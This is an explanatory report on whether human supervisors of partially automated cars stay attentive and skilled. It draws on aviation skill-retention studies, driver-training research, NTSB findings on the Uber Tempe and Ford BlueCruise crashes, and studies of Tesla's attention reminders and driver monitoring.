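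Software that tries to recover by itself, instead of handing back control as earlier versions did, would spare drivers the sudden demands that made the Cadillac drivers look at the dashboard. But after a smooth recovery, drivers may not realize, as they would after a handover, that the car had reached a limit. They would also have to judge within a second or two whether the recovery was working. The people who hit obstacles on Volvo's test track had to make a similar judgment about whether the car would brake, and they waited too long.

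Glance studies do not establish how attentive owners are when takeovers are this rare. The Cadillac drivers had a forced takeover every 21 miles, and Morando's team examined only moments when the driver switched Autopilot off. Repeating Fridman's study with a car that was a hundred times better would require more than 11 million miles of automated driving to collect as many tricky situations.

Measuring where drivers look is much easier because it does not require any failures. The Mercedes vehicles in Ebel and colleagues' study tracked the driver's eyes with a camera and sent the data to the company over the air. A manufacturer with such a fleet could compare glances before and after each software update to find out whether drivers look away more as the car needs less intervention.

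## Does supervising erode driving skill, and does training help?

A supervisor who takes over has to control the car by hand, often in a hurry. They also need to recognise hazards early, and it helps to know where their particular car tends to fail. Rare takeovers should affect these skills differently. Fridman's Tesla owners drove about two thirds of their miles without Autopilot, so someone like them who covers 12,000 miles a year still drives about 7,800 by hand and is unlikely to forget how to steer. But drivers who rarely see the car fail have little chance to learn from experience how it fails.

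### What airline pilots kept and lost

Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from aviation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) studied 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots still flew well by hand. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing which control movements to make, and then by hand without it. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both aids off, yet the group hardly ever strayed off course. During the descent, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the display and 15% by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant.

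One difference was significant, and it was the opposite of what lack of practice should have produced. When climbing away from an abandoned landing, the pilots flying by hand missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds with the display and an automatic throttle, but only 2 of 32 without either. Casner's team think this busy phase of the flight overwhelmed the pilots. They suspect the speed errors on the way down came from the automatic throttle, or from the pilots' understanding of how it works without the autopilot. That explanation might also fit the errors in the climb. If so, a half-automated vehicle can be harder to control than a fully manual one, which is a worry for drivers whose car stops steering but keeps controlling its speed, as Super Cruise usually did.

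The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the navigation computer, they had to use radio beacons, which they had all learned to do but no longer practised. All but one could still tune the equipment, but seven were wrong by at least two nautical miles about where they had to break off the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

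The researchers also gave each pilot three instrument faults with the usual warnings disabled. Because the pilots had to notice the faults themselves, the results are especially relevant to supervising a car.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
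| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many could not identify it in time. At least nine diagnosed the altimeter fault and still left their assigned altitude. Drivers often have less to diagnose, because braking is a reasonable response to many failures whatever their cause, but they also have much less time.

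None of this shows how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them the same way before they spent years with automation. Some may never have been good at navigating by beacon. The argument that they got worse relies on older work, especially a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills, but skills such as recalling procedures and keeping track of position had deteriorated significantly. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* describes the same pattern in research on other tasks, where skills that depend on mental effort fade more than mainly physical ones.

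Casner's team also asked the pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow the flight in their heads while the computer navigates, and lose them otherwise, which would make attentive supervising a form of practice. But a pilot who daydreams in a simulator could make mistakes that day without having lost any skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

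### Do drivers forget how to drive?

No study appears to have tested the same people's manual driving before and after several years with partial automation. The month-long and two-month field studies recorded what new users did with their eyes and hands, and would also have been too short to detect a slow loss of skill.

Researchers in Austria and Luxembourg first took up the question in *You Never Forget How to Drive* (Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues, 2016). A later online study, *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Meschtscherjakov, Trösterer and colleagues, 2018), found that "initial skilling" dominated "de-skilling", apparently meaning that people gained more skill when they learned to drive than they lost later. That fits the pilots' well-preserved hand control, but an online study cannot measure how people drive.

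SECAN-Lab's *Driver Questionniares* describes a survey that compares frequent drivers with people who have started driving again after a long break, to find out which skills disappear and how soon. Returning drivers are an imperfect substitute for people who supervise automation. The comparison could exaggerate the loss of skill, because returning drivers have had no practice, whereas supervisors still watch traffic and usually drive by hand some of the time. It could also miss a problem, because supervisors who sit behind the wheel every day may not realise they are out of practice, whereas someone who hasn't driven for five years knows it and will probably be careful.

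Some owners say they feel less capable. In interviews for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla drivers described discomfort, fear and a loss of control when driving manually. One used to be comfortable driving alone but now felt very uncomfortable when they had to take over. Another borrowed a friend's ordinary car for a road trip and was too scared to look away from the road.

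These people have lost confidence, which is different from losing skill. The driver who kept both eyes on the road may have driven the friend's car very well. A third owner felt out of control going downhill in an ordinary car, but mainly missed the Tesla's regenerative braking, which slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator and is unrelated to automated driving. Still, a driver who is afraid of driving manually may delay taking over, which would be dangerous even if their skill is intact.

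Drivers can also pick up habits from automation, such as following the vehicle ahead more closely after using adaptive cruise control. If the habit appears after a single half-hour drive, it is unlikely to reflect lost skill, because that is too little time to forget how to keep a safe distance. It may still make the next stretch of manual driving riskier.

### Seeing trouble before it starts

A driver who sees a car closing quickly on a slow lorry in the next lane can guess that the car will pull out. In *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, He, DeGuzman and Donmez tested whether experienced drivers are still better than novices at this when their own car drives itself. They put 32 people in a simulator with partial automation. Half were experienced drivers, who had held a full licence for 16 years on average, and half were novices, who had held theirs for 14 months on average.

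Each person did four drives of about five minutes, each ending with an event that could be predicted from earlier clues. Half of each group also had a word-search task on a touchscreen. Drivers counted as anticipating the event if they looked at a clue and then either acted (for example, by braking) or got ready to act (for example, by hovering a finger over the button that turns off the automation).

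Drivers did this in 38 of the 128 events. Experienced drivers had about three times the odds of doing so that novices had, and people with the touchscreen task had about a third of the odds of people without it. Experienced drivers also looked at the clues slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their advantage may therefore have come more from understanding what they saw than from looking at the clues more.

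Looking only at actions, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups. Experienced drivers stood out more for their preparation, accounting for seven of the eight times that someone only moved a hand into position. Getting ready may be the better response, because the automation could handle every event in the experiment. A supervisor with a finger on the button can wait to see what the car does and still step in quickly if it does nothing.

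Experience here means years of driving by hand. Of the 32 participants, 26 had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. The results suggest that skill at reading traffic carries over from driving to supervising, but they are not evidence that supervising maintains or builds that skill. This matters most for new drivers. Casner's team warn that their reassuring findings on hand control assume thorough initial training, and someone who uses automation as soon as they pass their test may never acquire the skills that the experienced drivers had.

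Experienced drivers were also about 17 years older on average and reported less complacency towards everyday automated devices such as cash machines, so caution could explain some of their readiness.

People may also fail to use a skill that they still have. In an earlier simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson, described by He and colleagues, the traffic lights ahead changed from amber to red. People driving by hand braked before the car in front did, while people supervising automation braked only afterwards. The supervisors presumably still knew what a red light meant, so more lessons in reading traffic would not help such supervisors much.

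### Learning how this car fails

When takeovers are rare, drivers' knowledge of the car's weaknesses should suffer most. Drivers learn these weaknesses quickly when failures are frequent and have a visible cause. He et al. cite an experiment by DeGuzman's team in which the steering assistance failed at breaks in the lane markings, and drivers looked at the road more in those places.

This knowledge can also go out of date, even if the driver remembers it. An owner who has learned that the car brakes late for roundabouts may be wrong after the next software update. Steering skill doesn't have this problem because the steering wheel still works the same way.

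Telling drivers about the automation's limits has the advantage of not requiring them to experience failures. In He's experiment, participants heard what the automation could not do, such as respond to stationary objects, and had to repeat the list until they got it right. All of them did so within a training session of about ten minutes, and then took a practice drive that included a cruise control failure. But every participant got the same training, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. Reciting a limit straight after hearing it is also weak evidence of what a driver will do months later, and on Volvo's test track, half an hour of training on the car's limits did not prevent crashes.

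Practice makes people respond faster to takeover requests. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite two on-road studies in which drivers' response times fell over repeated rides. They also cite one in which it took at least 15 seconds after a request before drivers were looking at the road as much as they do in normal manual driving. A training course could therefore produce fast response times without much improving how well drivers understand the traffic when they take the wheel. Responding faster to requests also doesn't help when the automation fails without issuing one.

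Few studies of ordinary driver training have tested how long its benefits last, according to the review *Are interventions effective at improving driving in older drivers?*, so it is unclear when a driver needs a refresher. The review also concludes that the most valuable programmes target each driver's own weaknesses. Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. According to its title, a 2011 paper by Boet and colleagues in the British Journal of Anaesthesia, cited by Casner's team, found that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator. Nobody knows whether skill at spotting a car's mistakes lasts as long.

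Without such tests, most of the advice comes from aviation. Trösterer, Meschtscherjakov and colleagues interviewed three pilots in depth for *What we can learn from pilots for handovers and (de)skilling* (2017). The 2018 paper by Meschtscherjakov's team also used pilot interviews, and recommends good initial driver education, repeated practice at transitions and help with judging how far to trust the car. The advice is sensible, but the interviews could not test whether it works for drivers. SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, thinks targeted training could be very helpful, for instance during driving lessons, but says opinions differ on whether to change formal training and driving tests.

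### Eight examiners in the back seat

If supervision is a learnable skill, experts in safe driving should be good at it. In November 2024, Bazilinskyy's team studied ten people who train Dutch driving examiners and analysed the recordings of eight of them.

The participants sat in the back of a Renault Espace behind a dummy steering wheel, with a screen showing the view through the windscreen. In front, hidden by a board, a professional driver imitated a Level 3 system in real traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. An experimenter sent takeover requests, and the participants responded by pressing two buttons on the wheel. The hidden driver did all the driving, so the study doesn't show how well the participants would have driven after taking control.

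Over an average of 73 minutes each, the examiners got 54 non-urgent requests and 34 urgent ones, four of which repeated a request they had not answered. They also took over 43 times without a request, which was about a third of all takeovers. Some did so because the car had left a large gap that invited others to cut in, or because it was holding up traffic.

The researchers conclude that the examiners treated a Level 3 system like a Level 2 system, since they kept checking the mirrors and neighbouring lanes when they could have looked away. They suggest requiring drivers to demonstrate active supervision before using a system that lets them stop watching, much as pilots must master manual flight before training on advanced autopilots.

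But the researchers had told the examiners that their main task was to monitor the system, and asked them to talk about what they saw. An experimenter sat beside them, and takeovers occurred about every five minutes on average. Most people would look attentive under those conditions. Without a comparison group of ordinary drivers, we can't tell how much of the examiners' vigilance came from their expertise.

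The examiners' reactions to the requests are more informative, because the instructions don't explain them as easily. They were supposed to respond at once to urgent requests, but they usually did the same for non-urgent ones, pressing the buttons first and working out what was happening during or after the takeover. One agreed that it had been a startle reaction. If people with this much training take control before they assess the situation, training ordinary drivers to respond faster may be the wrong aim. Ordinary drivers may need practice at what comes next, such as checking the mirrors before changing lanes.

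After a takeover request, the examiners also looked for its cause. They sometimes found none, in some cases because the experimenters had triggered the request at random. A real car's requests do have causes, but a driver who cannot see them learns only that the car sometimes needs them to take over. An explanation afterwards could teach the driver where the car fails.

### What safety drivers need to practise

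The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that companies re-evaluate their safety drivers periodically. Casner's results suggest showing drivers an unfamiliar failure and testing how soon they understand what the car is about to do. This would be more useful than having them drive around cones, which would mostly test control skills, which drivers retain well.

Training should use an unfamiliar failure because practice on the usual ones may not carry over to others. Seven of Casner's pilots said that their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, and they did no better than the other nine on any of the three faults. With groups that small, the study could have detected only a large benefit. The researchers suspect that such training covers only a few well-known failures. For cars, training could start with rural roads and complex intersections,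 which gave the automation the most trouble in the videos that Xiang and colleagues collected.

Aviation rules also require more frequent practice for skills that fade quickly. According to Casner and colleagues, pilots without passengers may fly by sight after almost two years without flying, but may fly by instruments, which demands more thought, only after a gap of no more than six months. A similar rule for safety drivers might require frequent practice at recognising failures and less frequent practice at vehicle handling. The right intervals are unknown, and it might be better to retrain drivers when the software changes than on a fixed schedule.

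*Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) cites TechCrunch's finding that sudden braking and swerving caused at least 24 reported injuries to safety drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. One Waymo driver missed 175 days of work after the car detected children in its path and braked hard. Another had a hand on or near the steering wheel when the wheel spun, bending the hand until the driver heard a crack. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* attributes 11 of the 2025 reports to Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo.

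These reports don't include the number of drivers at risk, so they give no injury rate. But they show that a real car's mistakes can be hard to learn from. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 their cars still braked too hard when the software wrongly detected something in the road. Drivers can hardly practise correcting an emergency stop that ends before they can react. They may instead learn to keep their hands clear of the wheel, which protects their fingers but delays the next takeover.

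### Does a worse car give better practice?

Frequent disengagements probably give drivers practice, mainly at recognising the car's weaknesses, as they seem to have done for Fridman's owners. They matter much less for hand control, which drivers can practise at any time by turning the automation off. A supervisor who watches the traffic closely may get some practice with general hazards even when the car makes no mistakes, if Casner's explanation of the pilots' results is right.

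Safety drivers in today's test cars get few of these lessons. Suppose a driver supervises 100 miles a day for 220 days a year (invented figures). At the rate Google reported for 2014–15, they would have about 18 reportable disengagements a year, and at Waymo's rate for 2025, about one. They would still take over many more times for routine reasons, but those takeovers mostly give them practice at physically controlling the car.

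A company can replace the lost practice without making the car worse. Twenty failures in one simulator session would equal the number of reportable disengagements a driver would see in about 17 years at the 2025 rate. The company could recreate failures from its entire fleet, so that drivers learn from what happened to others, and could show them afterwards what the car would have done. Casner's team cite good evidence that computer-based simulators might help to maintain pilots' cognitive skills. A manufacturer could do something similar for owners by sending each update with a short video that shows where the new version still fails, though this would only help owners who watched it.

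Supervisors can also practise while the car drives correctly. When an airliner's computer calculates where to start the descent, the crew are supposed to check the result with a rough calculation of their own. Someone supervising a car could similarly predict where it will start braking for a junction and compare the prediction with what it does. This gives immediate feedback and doesn't require the system to fail. Nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves driving skill, and owners may not want to make the effort on the way home from work.

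Simulator training can teach a supervisor what a failure looks like and what to do about it, but there is much less reason to think that it keeps them expecting one on the road. A safety driver who handles 20 staged failures on Monday knows that the real car almost never fails, and by Wednesday may be as slow to suspect a failure as before the training. Bursts of frequent targets did help people in visual search, but those bursts came during the search itself, not days earlier.

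## What did investigators find after crashes that a supervisor failed to prevent?

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had taken a three-week course that included watching for people crossing outside crosswalks, and she had supervised the car on the same 11-mile loop 73 times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame, used the car's sensor logs and a video of the driver to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash in detail.

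### Six seconds in Tempe

This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
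| 5.2 to 2.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, as an unknown object, a vehicle or a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Predicts an object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

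She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so it could not detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The car gave no alert during that second. If its permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, it did not brake hard to soften the impact. The supervisor got no warning of the failure until the last fifth of a second before impact.

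Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In the car's video she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much further than the video shows. A police officer who drove the same car slowly towards the site saw a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

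The safety driver looked down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She had put her phone there before setting off, and a television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. On her first loop that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the speed limit.

Yet about 19 minutes before the crash, when the show was already streaming, the system alerted her that it was disengaging and she took control within three seconds. She could evidently respond to a takeover request while neglecting the monitoring needed to notice a failure that triggers no alert.

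### The driver's fault, or the job's?

The case against the driver is strong. Uber banned phone use, and the NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because she was distracted by looking at her phone. She told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her since the disengagement 19 minutes earlier. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

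There is also a strong case that Uber should have foreseen this. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car. One watched the road, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make note-taking easier, so it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people.

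Uber had cameras pointed at its safety drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. It still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

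A second person might not have seen Herzberg either, especially while looking at a laptop, but the driver would have found it much harder to watch television for 40 minutes next to a colleague. The NTSB likewise thought that a second person would remind the driver of her responsibilities and help watch the road.

The two explanations are compatible, since an employee can be at fault for doing something her employer should have expected. I don't think her deliberate phone use excuses Uber, because a company that has caught 18 people doing the same thing knows that its ban is not enough. We can't calculate a violation rate from the 18 cases, though, because nobody knows how many recordings Uber checked.

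The NTSB called the driver's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Complacency in the narrow sense fits, because the car was a prototype with known limitations and she had no good reason to look away for 26 seconds. A vigilance decrement is a poor explanation, because she was looking down at the console before the car reached a public road.

It is less clear that the car's reliability made her complacent. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, but Uber's cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles at the time. At that rate, she would have intervened about 60 times over her 73 loops. The true number may have been much lower, since Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. But if it was near 60, regular failures did not keep her attentive, and Tempe is a poor example of Koopman's valley, in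 which failures are too rare to keep the supervisor alert.

### Two Fords, two stationary cars

Ford's BlueCruise is a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera monitors their gaze. In early 2024, two drivers using it hit stationary cars eight days apart, killing three people. Both crashes happened at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor their cars braked. The NTSB investigated both crashes and published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026).

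In San Antonio, the Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane, possibly because its driver was drunk. The road was lit, and the Ford driver had a clear line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at his speed. BlueCruise prompted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. In the last five seconds, he looked ahead for no more than about one second in total, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

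In Philadelphia, a driver had stopped in the left lane of a motorway to help another whose car had broken down. A Ford hit the rear car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her eyes pointed ahead throughout the last five seconds before the impact, but the car's camera photographed her two seconds before it holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel.

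Both cars' monitoring systems classified the driver as attentive during the last five seconds before the crash. In San Antonio, each brief look at the road reset the timer that triggers an alert. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it.

The cars failed to brake largely because of how Ford designed them. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its sensors have already detected that vehicle moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such a system to reach a high enough confidence level to act in these conditions.

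This helps explain Ford's statement to CNN, quoted by KTVZ, that investigators found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". A car can drive into a stationary vehicle at 75 mph without any part malfunctioning. Drivers are unlikely to discover this weakness in ordinary use, because they seldom meet a stopped car on an open motorway. The traffic they usually see stopping was still moving when the sensors first detected it.

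The NTSB attributed both drivers' distraction to relying too much on the automation. This explanation is more convincing for the San Antonio crash, because that driver had owned the car since it was new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand the system. Investigators could not interview the Philadelphia driver or find out how well she knew BlueCruise, and someone who is drunk, speeding and holding a phone might well have crashed while driving by hand. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and according to Newsday, the case had no trial date when the NTSB published its findings in March 2026.

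The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that can order recalls, had three pending investigations of BlueCruise at that point, according to the journalist David Shepardson.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the recall

NHTSA had already carried out a much larger investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it opened in 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these were fatal. In 59 of the 109 crashes for which NHTSA could judge visibility, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

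NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. Tesla did not agree with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads, and sent them a software update with more warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. It has since opened investigations into Full Self-Driving, in 2024 over crashes in poor visibility and in 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights.

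The 211 crashes are good evidence that many drivers failed to respond to hazards they could have seen. They do not show what share of all Autopilot crashes inattention caused, because NHTSA selected them partly on the basis that an attentive driver could have responded.

### Robotaxis with a monitor aboard

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could tell the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals. Even an attentive employee could not have swerved around an obstacle, so crashes under this arrangement are weak evidence about the attentiveness of people in the driver's seat.

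Tesla has to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA under an order that has applied to automated cars since 2021. The reports give basic facts, such as the date and what the car hit. Tesla withheld its descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, although Waymo and Zoox publish theirs.

Fortune counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, which seems far too many to be bad luck. If the crashes were independent, the true rate would be between one every 34,000 miles and one every 105,000, with 95% confidence. Even one every 105,000 miles is more than twice the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for the average American driver.

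But the two figures may not count the same things. A company with an employee in the car learns about every minor collision, while ordinary drivers often don't report them. The robotaxis also drove only in a city, where minor collisions are more common per mile than on motorways, and the mileage is an estimate. A fair comparison would use crashes of the same severity on similar streets, but the missing descriptions make that difficult.

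In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin without anyone from the company in the car, and observers saw other Teslas following the robotaxis. A person in a following car can help after a breakdown or a crash. But they are badly placed to prevent a crash, because they see the road from behind the robotaxi and may have only a second or two to act.

### The crashes that did not happen

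Investigators can establish in detail how supervision failed in a particular crash, but not how often it fails, because they rarely hear about the automation failures that supervisors corrected. In San Antonio, a driver without cruise control changed lanes to avoid the stopped Honda moments before the Ford hit it. We know about her only because she saw the crash in her mirror and called the police.

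Very different miss rates could produce the same pattern of crashes. In an invented example, a fleet has 10,000 failures and its supervisors are inattentive during 1,000 of them.

| | Attentive supervisors miss | Inattentive supervisors miss | Crashes | Share with an inattentive supervisor | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 1% | 50% | 590 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Fleet B | 0.1% | 5% | 59 | 85% | 0.59% |

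An investigator who picked crashes at random from either fleet would usually find that the supervisor had been looking at a phone. Supervisors in fleet A are ten times as likely to miss a failure as those in the other fleet, but the crash reports would look the same. To tell the fleets apart, the investigator would need to know how many failures the supervisors corrected, or at least how many miles each fleet drove.

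The count of crashes is incomplete. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learned about crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, which happens in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. The NTSB thinks the federal data on partial automation are probably not comprehensive, and has called for requirements that cars record crash data and notify manufacturers automatically.

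Ford's gaze-monitoring module saves the last five seconds of data after a crash or when a driver using BlueCruise brakes suddenly. The recordings of sudden braking could show where drivers were looking before successful takeovers, a comparison that crash investigations lack. But the data is currently hard to retrieve. In San Antonio, investigators had to remove the module from the car, and Ford needed a tool that is not sold commercially to read it.

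### When the takeover does the damage

In Waymo's 2018 crash in Mountain View, the test driver was alert and responded quickly when a car moved in from the left, but steered right, into the path of a motorcyclist passing on that side. According to Waymo, its simulations showed that the software would have avoided a collision by slowing down and moving over slightly within its lane. Waymo had an interest in that result, but the driver had only a moment to decide and had missed the motorcyclist, whom the test car's sensors were tracking.

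This error is the opposite of the one in Tempe, and it is a reason for companies to limit how much they encourage supervisors to take over whenever they have any doubt. A needless takeover is usually harmless, but swerving is riskier than braking lightly because the driver has to know what is in the next lane.

Uber's records include a similar case. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, the company logged 37 other crashes and incidents involving cars in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. This may have been a good takeover despite the crash, because a head-on collision would probably have been much worse.

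## Which measures keep supervisors attentive?

The drivers in the Tempe and San Antonio crashes were both subject to measures meant to keep them attentive. Uber banned phones and filmed its drivers, and Ford's system issued a prompt to look at the road eight seconds before the crash. A measure can work as designed and still leave the supervisor unready when the car fails. The important test is whether it lowers the miss rate, but most studies record something easier to measure, such as how soon a driver's hand returns to the wheel.

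### Reminders and lockouts

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results of the IIHS study in which 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month. The car measured force on the steering wheel. When the force was too low, the central screen silently showed a small icon, a line of text and a flashing blue light. If the driver did not respond for up to about 15 seconds, the car added a tone, then two tones. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

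The drivers got 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles, about one every three miles. They responded to 98% of them during the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (all drivers) | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.8 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

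Drivers learned from the reminders how long they could wait and what the sensor required, but not how to supervise. First-stage reminders became more frequent, and drivers' hands and eyes strayed more between them. By the fourth week, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around reminders, they also spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking away from both the road and the screen, and 9 points more on things unrelated to driving.

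Escalated reminders became rarer, which has some value because they were a sign of worse attention. Drivers looked at the road 62% of the time in the ten seconds before an escalated reminder, compared with 77% before an ordinary one. But the study had no group without reminders, so it could not have detected whether inattention might have grown faster without them. The researchers also measured attention only around the reminders, not over whole trips.

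Mueller's team conclude that lockouts deter serious misuse. The evidence is weak, because only four drivers were locked out, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Two drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on within two seconds of a lockout, which suggests that they hadn't understood it. In eight of the nine lockouts where the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. The harshest penalty was therefore often given to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it. They had ignored a series of warnings, but the sensor data did not show that they were looking away.

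Reminders can also distract drivers. While a first-stage reminder was showing, drivers looked at the road only 56% of the time, largely because they were looking at the screen. At three seconds per reminder, they lose about 0.6 seconds of watching the road each time, or three and a half minutes per 1,000 miles. That is worthwhile if the reminder brings back someone who was reading a message, but has no benefit if the driver was already watching. Slowing the car down is riskier because it happens in a live traffic lane. Some cars also make an emergency call at that point.

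Drivers who are looking elsewhere can also easily miss a silent icon. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) ran three test-track experiments with prototypes and found that the best ways of handing control back to the driver included a non-visual signal. Manufacturers often start with gentle alerts because a loud alarm may startle the driver into swerving or braking hard, and because constant noise annoys people. Mueller's team suggest starting alerts earlier and escalating them faster, which would shorten the periods drivers learn to exploit, but they have not tested this.

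### What the sensors measure

Cars use sensors that measure turning force or detect touch to judge whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, and cameras to track the head or eyes. As Mueller and colleagues point out, no system on the market can detect what a driver is thinking, so all of them infer attention from behaviour.

Inferring attention from a driver's hands or gaze can produce false alarms and can also miss inattention. Autopilot often reminded drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Yet five of the Volvo drivers who hit a garbage bag had been watching the road, and Ford's cameras classified the drivers in both fatal crashes as attentive just before the crashes.

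Even an accurate monitor will produce many false alerts if supervisors are usually attentive. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a supervisor is inattentive in 5% of ten-second periods, and that the monitor flags 90% of those periods and 5% of the others. In 1,000 periods it gives 45 correct alerts and about 48 false ones. Drivers who find that about half the alerts are wrong have a reason to treat them as a nuisance. A less sensitive monitor would give fewer false alerts but miss more real lapses.

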